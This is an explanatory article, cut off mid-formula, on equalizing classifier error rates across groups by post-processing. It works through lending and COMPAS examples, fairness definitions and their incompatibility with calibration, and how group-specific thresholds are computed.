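# Post-processing classifiers to equalize error rates across groups, and what it costs to need group membership at test time

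## Background: how a classifier's errors can differ between groups

A classifier is a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort new cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use classifiers to help make decisions about people. A classifier that makes few mistakes overall can still make many more mistakes, or more harmful ones, about one group than about another. Post-processing is one way to correct this. It leaves the trained classifier as it is and changes how its outputs become decisions, usually by giving each group its own cut-off.

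Most classifiers give each person a score rather than a yes or no. The score is higher when the favorable outcome (here, repaying the loan) is more likely. Whoever uses the classifier then picks a threshold, and applicants who score above it get the loan. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the score is a true probability, a threshold of 0.5 gives the most correct decisions. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive explainer from Google by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, describes a hypothetical bank that makes $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. That bank would do better with a threshold of 0.7, the score at which expected gain equals expected loss.

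### One lender, two groups

Take a lender with 2,000 applicants, half of them in group A and half in group B. (In real life nobody would learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The example pretends that somebody does.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 800 | 200 |
| Repayers who get the loan | 760 | 100 |
| Defaulters | 200 | 800 |
| Defaulters who get the loan | 100 | 40 |
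| Base rate | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 5% |
| Share of the group who get the loan | 86% | 14% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose actual outcome is favorable. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who get the loan, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get it. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender turns away. It equals one minus the true positive rate, so it is 5% in A and 50% in B.

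The lender is right about 860 people in each group, so comparing only accuracy would show no disparity. But a creditworthy person is nearly certain to get a loan in A and has an even chance in B. Most of the mistakes about A are loans to people who then default.

Accuracy hides this because it averages over repayers and defaulters in whatever proportion the group happens to contain them:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

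The lender's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86 for B. Most of its correct decisions are approvals of repayers in A and refusals of defaulters in B.

Equalizing error rates can even create a gap in accuracy. If the lender approved 95% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in B, as it does in A, its accuracy in B would fall to 59%. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) proves that equal error rates and equal accuracy cannot in general both hold when base rates differ. The exception is a classifier that is right equally often about repayers and defaulters, because the base rate then drops out of the formula.

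Writers use the phrase "accuracy disparity" for both gaps, so it is safer to say "a gap in overall accuracy" or "a gap in error rates." *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) defines accuracy parity as an equal probability of correct classification in every group, which the lender in the table achieves. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes equal true positive rates as a way to make a model's accuracy equivalent between subgroups, and the lender fails badly by that standard.

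The pattern also occurs outside invented examples. *Value Cards* (2020), a kit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, includes a model with an accuracy of 69.9% for White people and 65.2% for African American people, a difference of under five points. Its false positive rates are 21.9% and 40.8%, and its false negative rates are 49.0% and 25.8%.

The tool British police use to match photographs of suspects against the Police National Database had a larger gap between groups. A "positive" here is a match, rather than a loan as in lending, so a false positive harms the person. At a lower setting of the tool, analysts found false positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant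 bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but did not learn of the problem until the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

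### Where the gap comes from

The counts in the table can arise even if the lender's scores are accurate and it holds both groups to the same standard. Suppose its model gives only four scores, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and each score is the true probability of repayment in both groups, so 90% of the people who score 0.9 repay, whether they belong to A or to B. In A, 790 people score 0.9, 70 score 0.7, 130 score 0.3 and 10 score 0.1. In B the numbers are 10, 130, 70 and 790. A single threshold of 0.5 then produces exactly the counts in the table. The lender refuses half of B's repayers because they score 0.3 or 0.1. The model has no information that sets them apart from the many defaulters in their group.

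Changing the threshold changes both rates. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender approves ten people in B, for a true positive rate of 4.5% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At 0.5 the rates are 50% and 5%, and at 0.2 they are 60.5% and 11%. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve of a good score climbs steeply toward the top left corner, where every repayer gets a loan and no defaulter does, while the curve of a score no better than chance follows the diagonal. Each group has its own curve, and a shared threshold usually corresponds to a different point on each.

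*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of this with 20,000 people in two groups of equal size. The signal behind the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, so the ROC curves coincide. At any shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, as A does in the table. The same evidence implies a higher probability in the group where the outcome is more common, so larger shares of both its positives and its negatives score above the threshold. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30, which is the simplest form of post-processing, equalizes the false positive rates at 26.9%.

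Error rates can also differ between groups for reasons other than base rates. In an example from Wattenberg and colleagues, "blue" and "orange" applicants are equally likely to repay, but their scores have different distributions, and the orange group receives fewer loans under the most profitable single threshold. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, points to a shortage of data as another cause. A model tends to predict less accurately for a group that supplied few of its training examples, particularly if that group differs from the others in ways relevant to the prediction.

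### What "equal" could mean

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro set out the post-processing method along with two requirements on error rates. Equal opportunity is the requirement that true positive rates be the same in every group:

Pr(loan | repays, group A) = Pr(loan | repays, group B)

In the table, the lender approves 95% of A's repayers and 50% of B's. To satisfy equal opportunity without changing A's rate, it would have to approve 190 of B's 200 repayers instead of 100. Equal opportunity does not restrict how the lender treats defaulters.

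Equalized odds adds that condition by requiring both true positive rates and false positive rates to be the same in every group. If we know whether a person repays, learning their group then tells us nothing more about the decision. The lender fails both requirements, and A's defaulters get loans ten times as often as B's.

Demographic parity requires that every group get favorable decisions at the same rate, regardless of who repays. Here the rates are 86% and 14%, so the requirement is not met. A lender with perfect foresight would also fail it, because it would approve 80% of A and 20% of B. The same lender would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues count in favor of those two definitions. Ten years later, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still presents all three definitions as the standard notions.

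A score is calibrated within groups if a given value means the same chance of the favorable outcome in every group. The four-score model's scores have this property by construction, but the decisions made from them fail all three of the other tests. The decisions aren't calibrated either, since 88% of the people approved in A repay, compared with 71% in B. The *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that turning a many-valued score into a yes or no typically destroys calibration. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general have both calibration within groups and equal error rates.

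### Three places to intervene

To close one of these gaps, an engineer can change the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by reweighting or resampling past cases before training. In-processing changes the objective that the model optimizes during training. One such technique trains a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's outputs, and penalizes the classifier whenever that prediction is correct. According to *Classification*, intervening during training can preserve the most accuracy because the optimizer accounts for the fairness requirement from the start.

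But many organizations cannot change the data or the training. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, gives the usual reasons: a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule, or an API (an interface through which one program queries another) returns predictions but no information about how the model was built. Wattenberg and colleagues call a lack of control over the scoring system "a common case". *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) recommends post-processing for detectors that are too large to retrain practically.

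Post-processing adjusts decisions using a model's scores, without access to its internals. In the method of Hardt and colleagues, an analyst takes a sample of people whose scores, groups and true outcomes are known and uses it to set a threshold for each group, choosing randomly between two thresholds where equalized odds requires it. The psychologist Robert Thorndike had already proposed group thresholds for test scores in 1971, so that the share of each group who pass would match the share who would actually succeed.

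### Why leaving group membership out is not enough

Many people first think of a simpler approach, which is to keep race and sex out of the model's inputs. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning. Much of its appeal is that anyone can check it by reading the list of features.

Deleting the sensitive attribute fails to remove the information it held, because other features encode it too. ZIP code is the familiar example, but no single feature has to be strongly correlated with the attribute. *Classification* reports that, at the time of writing, visiting pinterest.com had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many correlations of that size, and together they can identify gender quite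 accurately. If a model used the sensitive attribute and an engineer deletes it, retraining will tend to recover the same information from the remaining features and produce essentially the same classifier. Hardt and colleagues call these features "redundant encodings".

One could also delete every feature that correlates strongly with group membership, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. With thousands of weakly correlated features, it is hard to know where to stop, and the deletions remove information that helps distinguish repayers from defaulters. In credit pricing, Gillis and Spiess (2019) found that forbidding inputs does not by itself ensure equal prices and can widen the differences between protected groups.

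The lender in the table has a 45-point gap in true positive rates between groups even though it applies the same threshold to everyone. Its rule is group-blind, meaning that it does not take group membership as an input at test time, when the trained classifier is applied to a new person.

The standard correction is a group-aware rule. It needs each new applicant's score and group, because the group determines which threshold applies. According to a comparison of methods in *CAFP* (2026), equalized-odds post-processing requires no retraining and no access to the model's internals, but it uses the protected attribute at test time. A lender cannot tell which threshold to use if it has not asked applicants for their race, and even if it has, the law may forbid it to use the answer.

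## Choosing which gap to close

A lender has to decide which rate to equalize before it can compute a threshold for each group. Equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal approval rates usually require different thresholds, and when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy every reasonable criterion at once. The choice depends mainly on whom each kind of mistake harms.

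| Decision | Mistake that wrongs the person | The opposite mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | A repayer goes without credit | The lender loses money and the borrower defaults |
| Bail | The court detains someone who would not have reoffended | The court releases someone who then commits a crime |
| Fraud flag | The bank freezes an honest customer's account | A fraud goes through, and the bank or a customer pays |
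| Medical screening | A sick patient gets no follow-up test | A healthy patient has an unnecessary follow-up test |

Equal opportunity deals with the middle column. It is enough when the opposite mistake mainly harms whoever runs the classifier. A bank that approves too many defaulters in one group loses its own money. This argument is weaker if a default also does lasting harm to the borrower. Group A's defaulters get loans ten times as often as group B's, so group A may be getting more harm along with more credit. In that case the false positive rates should be equal too, as equalized odds requires.

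Hardt and colleagues illustrate the difference with credit scores that predict better for white borrowers than for minority borrowers. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that extra accuracy to turn away a larger share of white applicants who would default than of minority applicants who would default. Equalized odds forbids this, but it costs the lender more because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst.

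In bail decisions, releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime harms the victims, who have no say in the threshold. If victims mostly belong to the same community as the person released, equalizing only the rate of wrongful detention could leave one community less safe than another. Fraud flags raise the same problem when customers absorb the losses from missed fraud.

The term "false positive" can be confusing here because criminal justice researchers call a prediction of reoffending a "positive". Their false positive is a person labeled high-risk who does not reoffend. Equal false positive rates in this sense are equivalent to equal opportunity when release is the favorable decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term this way when it pairs detention with equal false positive rates. It pairs screening tests with equal false negative rates. For a clinical score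 that a physician compares to a single threshold, it uses calibration.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out how a gap in error rates becomes a gap in punishment. Suppose a judge gives everyone with a low-risk label the minimum sentence and everyone with a high-risk label the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then

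(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

With sentences of 6 and 24 months and a gap of 20 percentage points, that comes to 3.6 months. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high-risk label is then a benefit, and the harmful error is wrongly labeling someone low-risk.

Demographic parity ignores outcomes. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to take people from each group in equal proportion. She finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without bad intent if the lender has little training data on the second group. An advantage of demographic parity is that it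 doesn't require knowing who would have repaid.

Equal overall accuracy is a weaker choice. The lender in the earlier table achieves it while turning away half of B's repayers. Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, whereas Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Weighting the mistakes differently only partly helps. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) equalized a weighted combination of the two error rates between middle-aged adults and seniors in a heart disease dataset, counting a missed condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. The two groups could still expect different kinds of error.

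### Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of approved people who repay. It is the closest equivalent of calibration for a yes-or-no decision. Chouldechova used an identity that links precision to the error rates to show the conflict.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The lender approves N × p × (true positive rate) repayers and N × (1 − p) × (false positive rate) defaulters. The ratio of defaulters to repayers among the people it approves is also (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

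false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

For group A this is 4 × (100/760) × 0.95 = 0.5, and for group B it is 0.25 × (40/100) × 0.5 = 0.05, as in the table.

Suppose precision and true positive rates are the same in both groups. Then only the first factor can differ, and the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. For A and B the ratio is 4 / 0.25, so A's false positive rate would have to be 16 times B's. The false positive rates can match only if the base rates match or if the lender approves no defaulters, which makes both false positive rates zero.

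This settles the matter for decisions, but scores need a separate argument because decisions made from a calibrated score need not be equally precise across groups, as the four-score model showed. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: calibration within groups, the same average score for repayers in every group, and the same average score for defaulters in every group.

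Pleiss and colleagues give a short geometric proof, and the algebra behind it is simple. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the base rate p. That average is also p times the repayers' average score plus (1 − p) times the defaulters' average score. Rearranging gives

p × (1 − repayers' average score) = (1 − p) × defaulters' average score

Unless every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0, only one value of p satisfies the equation once we fix the two average scores, so two groups with different base rates cannot share both averages. In the four-score model, repayers average 0.86 in A and 0.43 in B, and defaulters average 0.57 in A and 0.14 in B. The average defaulter in A scores higher than the average repayer in B, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

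Approximate fairness runs into the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to human judgment as well as algorithms. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates are incompatible even with a weaker form of calibration.

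The lender has some flexibility if it treats the score and the decision separately. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when a calibrated score can support decisions with equal error rates. Group thresholds can do something similar, since they change the decisions but not the score. The identity implies that the precision of those decisions will still differ between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behavior in response to the rule, equal precision and equal error rates can sometimes both hold.

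### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this work responded to an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been labeled low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

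Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups, and Flores and colleagues showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova examined the same data, on 6,150 defendants, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the identity, if precision and true positive rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the true positive rates differed too.

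Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge, so the gap did not come only from differences in criminal history.

How a court uses the score determines which side has the better case. A judge who weighs it with other evidence needs a 7 to mean the same risk for defendants of every race. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the judge has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. But if a high-risk label more or less decides who stays in jail, calibration does little for people the court wrongly detains, and black defendants face that mistake more often.

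An agency that has to give something up can keep precision equal across groups and match one error rate, or let precision differ and match both. Chouldechova found that, at equal precision, bringing the false positive rate for black defendants down to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova leans toward letting precision differ, at least in some cases. An agency can do this by giving each group its own high-risk cutoff. Even a small difference in precision makes a wide range of error rates possible. Narla concludes from this conflict that a study reporting only one fairness measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

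### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of both goals a developer could keep. They proved that calibration is compatible with one constraint on errors, such as equal false negative rates, and that adding a second forces perfect prediction. (For scores, they define the false negative rate as one minus the average score of repayers.)

The method for reaching this compromise is strange. It assumes that developers have already made the scores for the worse-served group as good as they can. Equality then has to come from making the other group's scores worse. The algorithm picks some members of the better-served group at random, discards their scores and gives them the group's base rate instead. The scores stay calibrated, because the base rate is the right probability for a random member of the group. The share of people who lose their scores is

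(worse-served group's error rate − better-served group's error rate) / (error rate if everyone got the base rate − better-served group's error rate)

where the base rate in the denominator is that of the better-served group. Suppose repayers average 0.80 in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 0.65 in another group. The false negative rates are 0.20 and 0.35, and giving everyone in the first group the base rate would raise its rate to 0.50. The share is 0.15 / 0.30, so half of the first group would lose their individual scores on a coin toss.

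Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method makes fewer errors than theirs while staying calibrated and keeping the error rate equal across groups. They still call their method unsatisfactory because it randomizes some predictions, which most practitioners would object to in health care or criminal justice.

Sometimes even coin tosses cannot close the gap. If the four-score lender gave everyone in A the base rate, A's repayers would average 0.80, still far above the 0.43 that B's repayers average. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS, where matching black defendants' false positive rate would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than no information. On an income dataset, the method equalized false negative rates between men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration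 or equal error rates. For COMPAS, they thought more data or better features for black defendants would help most.

### Equal precision, and leaving some cases undecided

A lender that chooses calibration might try to make its decisions equally precise across groups. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single threshold generally fails to do this, even with calibrated scores. Separate thresholds can succeed if the same scores occur in every group. The shared precision must lie between the highest base rate of any group and the highest score, which are 80% and 90% for the lender.

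Near the bottom of that range, the lender approves almost everyone in A but can approve only about 20 people in B (the ten who score 0.9 and ten of those who score 0.7). About 16 of them repay, so the true positive rate in B falls from 50% to 8%. Canetti and colleagues object to this on social justice grounds, because the disadvantaged group faces the stricter standard. They found the same pattern in the COMPAS data, where thresholds that equalized precision were more lenient toward white defendants.

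*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) derives the most accurate rule that equalizes both precision and the share of refused people who would have repaid. On FICO credit scores, the most accurate rule without a fairness constraint had a precision of 91% for white borrowers and 79% for black borrowers. The constrained rule achieves 91% for both by approving fewer black borrowers and making some decisions about white borrowers at random.

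Canetti and colleagues also considered a classifier that defers some cases to a person or a more careful test. It can defer cases so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Their base rates are then also equal, which is one of the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. Any shared threshold then gives both groups equal precision and equal error rates among the cases the classifier decides.

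With COMPAS, this meant deferring roughly 25% of all cases if the deferrals came only from white defendants, and 36% if they came only from black defendants. Many of the deferred cases had very high or very low scores, where the classifier was most confident. Deferring uncertain cases from the middle of the range meant deferring less than 20% of cases, but it equalized only the reliability of high-risk and low-risk labels.

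Deferral is attractive when a better decision can be made later with little harm or expense, as with a second medical test. A defendant, however, may have to wait in jail for another hearing, and the judge who then decides can make mistakes too. The impossibility results still apply to the whole process, including the deferred cases.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

Apart from demographic parity, all these criteria compare decisions with recorded outcomes, and the record may be wrong. COMPAS researchers wanted to know who committed another crime, but could see only who was caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, an audit based on these records can mislead.

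In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each group reoffend. In both groups, a tool labels 300 of those 400 and 120 of the other 600 high-risk, so its true error rates are equal. Police catch 75% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, regardless of label. The people with no recorded offense therefore include 100 uncaught reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. Counting them as non-reoffenders gives measured false positive rates of 28% and 34%. An analyst who adjusted the tool to close this measured gap would create a real one that favors the second group, which police watch less closely.

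Lenders usually learn about repayment only from people who got loans, a separate problem that the earlier table ignored. The lender in the table would see that 760 of its 860 borrowers in A repaid, along with 100 of its 140 borrowers in B. It could compute precision from these numbers but not the true positive rate, because its records would not show that 100 of the applicants it refused in B would have repaid. If it used only its own borrowers, it would calculate a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and conclude that equal opportunity held.

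Data from other lenders can supply some of the missing data. Hardt and colleagues used credit data that recorded whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account known to the credit bureau TransUnion. People with no credit anywhere would still be missing.

Changing the data can also hide a disparity. Narla describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalize base rates. The usual measures suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups.

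### Two explanations for the same statistics

Even with perfect records, the statistics may not reveal whether a score is unfair. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary situations.

In the first case, the lender knows what language people speak at home, which reveals their group, and something about their financial activity, which is related to group only through repayment. The two groups repay at different rates, so the most accurate score uses both features and lowers some people's scores because of their group, which looks like profiling. Using financial activity alone avoids this and satisfies equalized odds.

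In the second, a person's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier than the other. The most accurate score uses wealth alone. This violates equalized odds, though many people would find it acceptable. Correcting the violation means adjusting the score by group, which Hardt and colleagues compare to affirmative action.

The two situations can produce exactly the same data. Let A be +1 for one group and −1 for the other, with equal numbers in each, and let Y be +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In the first situation, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second repay. Financial activity equals Y plus standard normal noise, and the best score is A + financial activity. In either group, the chance that someone with score s repays is 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)).

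In the second situation, let wealth have the same distribution within each group as that score had, and let a person with wealth s repay with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)). Group, score and outcome then occur together in the same proportions as in the first situation. The corrected score is also the same in both situations, since it equals the best score minus A.

An auditor who has only group membership, scores and outcomes therefore cannot tell the two situations apart with any test. Both violate equalized odds and satisfy calibration within groups. Adding the features to the data does not help unless the auditor also knows what they mean and what causes what, because wealth could be the sum of the other two features.

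Hardt and colleagues therefore describe their approach as "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". In their view, satisfying or violating the criterion does not prove that a classifier is fair or unfair. A gap in error rates is a reason to investigate how the lender or court reaches its decisions.

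## Computing the corrected decision rule

Once a lender has chosen which rates to equalize, it needs a rule that equalizes them with as few mistakes as possible. Approving everyone, or no one, would satisfy equalized odds but make many mistakes. The calculation depends on whether the classifier gives scores or only yes-or-no predictions, and on whether the lender wants equal opportunity or equalized odds.

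### The data the rule needs

The lender needs people's actual outcomes only to fit the rule, but it needs their scores and group membership both then and at test time. (If the classifier gives no scores, its yes-or-no prediction takes the place of the score.)

| | To fit the rule | To apply it at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | Yes | No (nobody knows it yet) |
| Score or prediction | Yes | Yes |
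| Group membership | Yes | Yes |

The original model still uses the applicant's other features to produce the score, but the correction does not. Two applicants in the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of a loan, even if they differ in other ways. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a "derived predictor".

The lender doesn't need individual records to fit the rule. With yes-or-no predictions and two groups, it needs only eight counts, which are the numbers of approved repayers, refused repayers, approved defaulters and refused defaulters in each group. Hardt and colleagues point out that an analyst could therefore fit the rule under differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Their procedures treat the frequencies in the sample as exact, so the groups' error rates will match on new applicants only as well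 as the sample represents those applicants.

### When there are only yes-or-no predictions

Some vendors return a decision and no score. The lender then has no threshold to move, and all it can do is override some of the decisions at random. For each group it chooses two probabilities: the chance that an approval stands ("keep") and the chance that a refusal turns into an approval ("gain"). With two groups, that makes four probabilities. The new rates in a group are

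new true positive rate = keep × true positive rate + gain × (1 − true positive rate)

new false positive rate = keep × false positive rate + gain × (1 − false positive rate)

In this example, groups C and D each have 1,000 people, half of whom would repay. The classifier's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but its true positive rate is 80% in C and 60% in D.

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
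| C, approved | 400 | 100 |
| C, refused | 100 | 400 |
| D, approved | 300 | 100 |
| D, refused | 200 | 400 |

The classifier is right about 80% of C and 70% of D, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

We can plot each group's rates as a point, with the false positive rate first. For C, following the classifier gives (0.2, 0.8), refusing everyone gives (0, 0), approving everyone gives (1, 1), and reversing every decision the classifier makes gives (0.8, 0.2). These points are the corners of a parallelogram. Hardt and colleagues proved that by varying keep and gain, the lender can reach every point in this parallelogram and no others. For D, the corners are (0, 0), (0.2, 0.6), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.4).

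Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender has to choose from the area where the parallelograms overlap. Here D's lies entirely inside C's. The most accurate point in it is (0.2, 0.6), where D already is, so D's decisions stay as they are. For C, the lender has to solve

0.8 × keep + 0.2 × gain = 0.6

0.2 × keep + 0.8 × gain = 0.2

The solution is keep = 73.3% and gain = 6.7%. The lender keeps a random 73.3% of C's 500 approvals and approves a random 6.7% of C's 500 refusals. That leaves C with 300 approved repayers and 100 approved defaulters, the same as D. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in C and from 75% to 70% overall. Nobody in D is better off, an outcome known as levelling down.

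With more groups or different costs, the answer is harder to see from a drawing, but a computer can find it by solving a linear program. This is an optimization problem in which the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. A lender that approved nobody would make 1,000 errors here, one for each repayer. Each repayer it approves removes an error and each defaulter it approves adds one, so the number of errors is

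1,000 − 300 × keep(C) + 300 × gain(C) − 200 × keep(D) + 200 × gain(D)

The program makes this as small as possible while keeping all four probabilities between 0 and 1 and satisfying two equations:

0.8 × keep(C) + 0.2 × gain(C) = 0.6 × keep(D) + 0.4 × gain(D)

0.2 × keep(C) + 0.8 × gain(C) = 0.2 × keep(D) + 0.8 × gain(D)

The first equation sets the true positive rates equal, and the second sets the false positive rates equal. The solution above gives 600 errors among 2,000 people, up from 500 before the correction. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) write out the program for any two groups and note that it can have more than one best solution.

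For equal opportunity, the lender drops the equation for false positive rates. It then keeps 75% of C's approvals and all of C's refusals. Both groups have a true positive rate of 60%, and C's false positive rate falls to 15%. The lender makes 575 errors, for an accuracy of 71.25%.

The best solution can change abruptly with how heavily the lender weighs each kind of error. The lender could also achieve equal opportunity by raising D's true positive rate to C's 80%, which means approving a random half of the D applicants it would otherwise refuse. That produces 600 errors, so a lender that counts all errors equally would lower C's rate instead. But if turning away a repayer is more than 1.125 times as bad as approving a defaulter, the program raises D's rate and leaves C's unchanged.

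Users of ready-made code should check what it minimizes. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), part of the company's AIF360 fairness toolkit, solves for the same four probabilities, but it minimizes the false positive rate minus the true positive rate, added up over the groups, without regard to how many people repay. This makes no difference for C and D. But if only 20% of each group repaid and the classifier's error rates were the same as before, the point (0.2, 0.6) would give the wrong decision for 24% of people, while refusing everyone would be wrong for only 20%. A program that minimized errors would refuse everyone. IBM's would stay at (0.2, 0.6), which many lenders would prefer despite the extra errors.

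The same code calculates how many decisions to change in each batch and rounds that number down, instead of drawing a random number for each person. A lender that used the probabilities for C and D and ran the code on one applicant at a time would never change a decision, because 26.7% of one approval rounds down to zero.

### Scores and equal opportunity

With scores, the lender can move the thresholds instead of overriding decisions at random. To achieve equal opportunity it gives each group one fixed threshold, which it finds as follows:

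1. Pick a true positive rate for both groups to share, such as 80%.
2. In each group, find the threshold that 80% of repayers score above.
3. Count the defaulters who also score above their group's threshold, and add up the cost of all the mistakes.
4. Repeat with other true positive rates and keep the cheapest.

The lender searches over only one number, the shared rate, however many groups there are. If each ROC curve bends only one way, the total cost falls to a minimum and then rises as the shared rate increases, so the lender can use a quick method called ternary search. The lender tries the rates one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the rate with the higher cost, and repeats the process on what remains. Twenty rounds narrow the range from 100 percentage points to about 0.03.

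The invented data on financial activity and wealth from the end of the previous section make a good example. Call the groups H and L. They are the same size, and 88.1% of H and 11.9% of L repay. Within each group, the scores of repayers and of defaulters follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The means are 2 for repayers and 0 for defaulters in H, and 0 and −2 in L. (These scores are not probabilities, but a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of repaying in either group.)

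A single threshold of 0 gives the most accurate decisions, with 92.0% correct in each group. But it approves 97.7% of H's repayers and only 50% of L's. Searching over the shared true positive rate gives these results:

| True positive rate in both groups | Threshold in H | Threshold in L | False positive rate in both groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.48 | −0.52 | 7.0% | 81.5% |
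| 80% | 1.16 | −0.84 | 12.3% | 83.8% |
| 84.1% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 0.72 | −1.28 | 23.6% | 83.2% |
| 95% | 0.36 | −1.64 | 36.1% | 79.4% |

The best thresholds are 1 for H and −1 for L. With these, the lender approves 84.1% of repayers and 15.9% of defaulters in each group, and correctly classifies 84.1% of each group.

The lender asked only for equal true positive rates, but the false positive rates match too, so the same thresholds satisfy equalized odds. The rates match because H and L have the same ROC curve, with each point on it reached at a threshold 2 higher in H than in L. Hardt and colleagues call these "matching" ROC curves, and a lender whose score has them never needs to randomize.

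Another way to find the thresholds is to give the lender a bonus for approving repayers in the group with the lower true positive rate. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, proved that the best rule has this form for several fairness criteria. Let s be a person's probability of repaying. Refusing them is a mistake with probability s, and approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − s. For equal opportunity, the bonus lowers the cost of approval to

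1 − s − bonus × s / (the group's repayers as a share of everyone)

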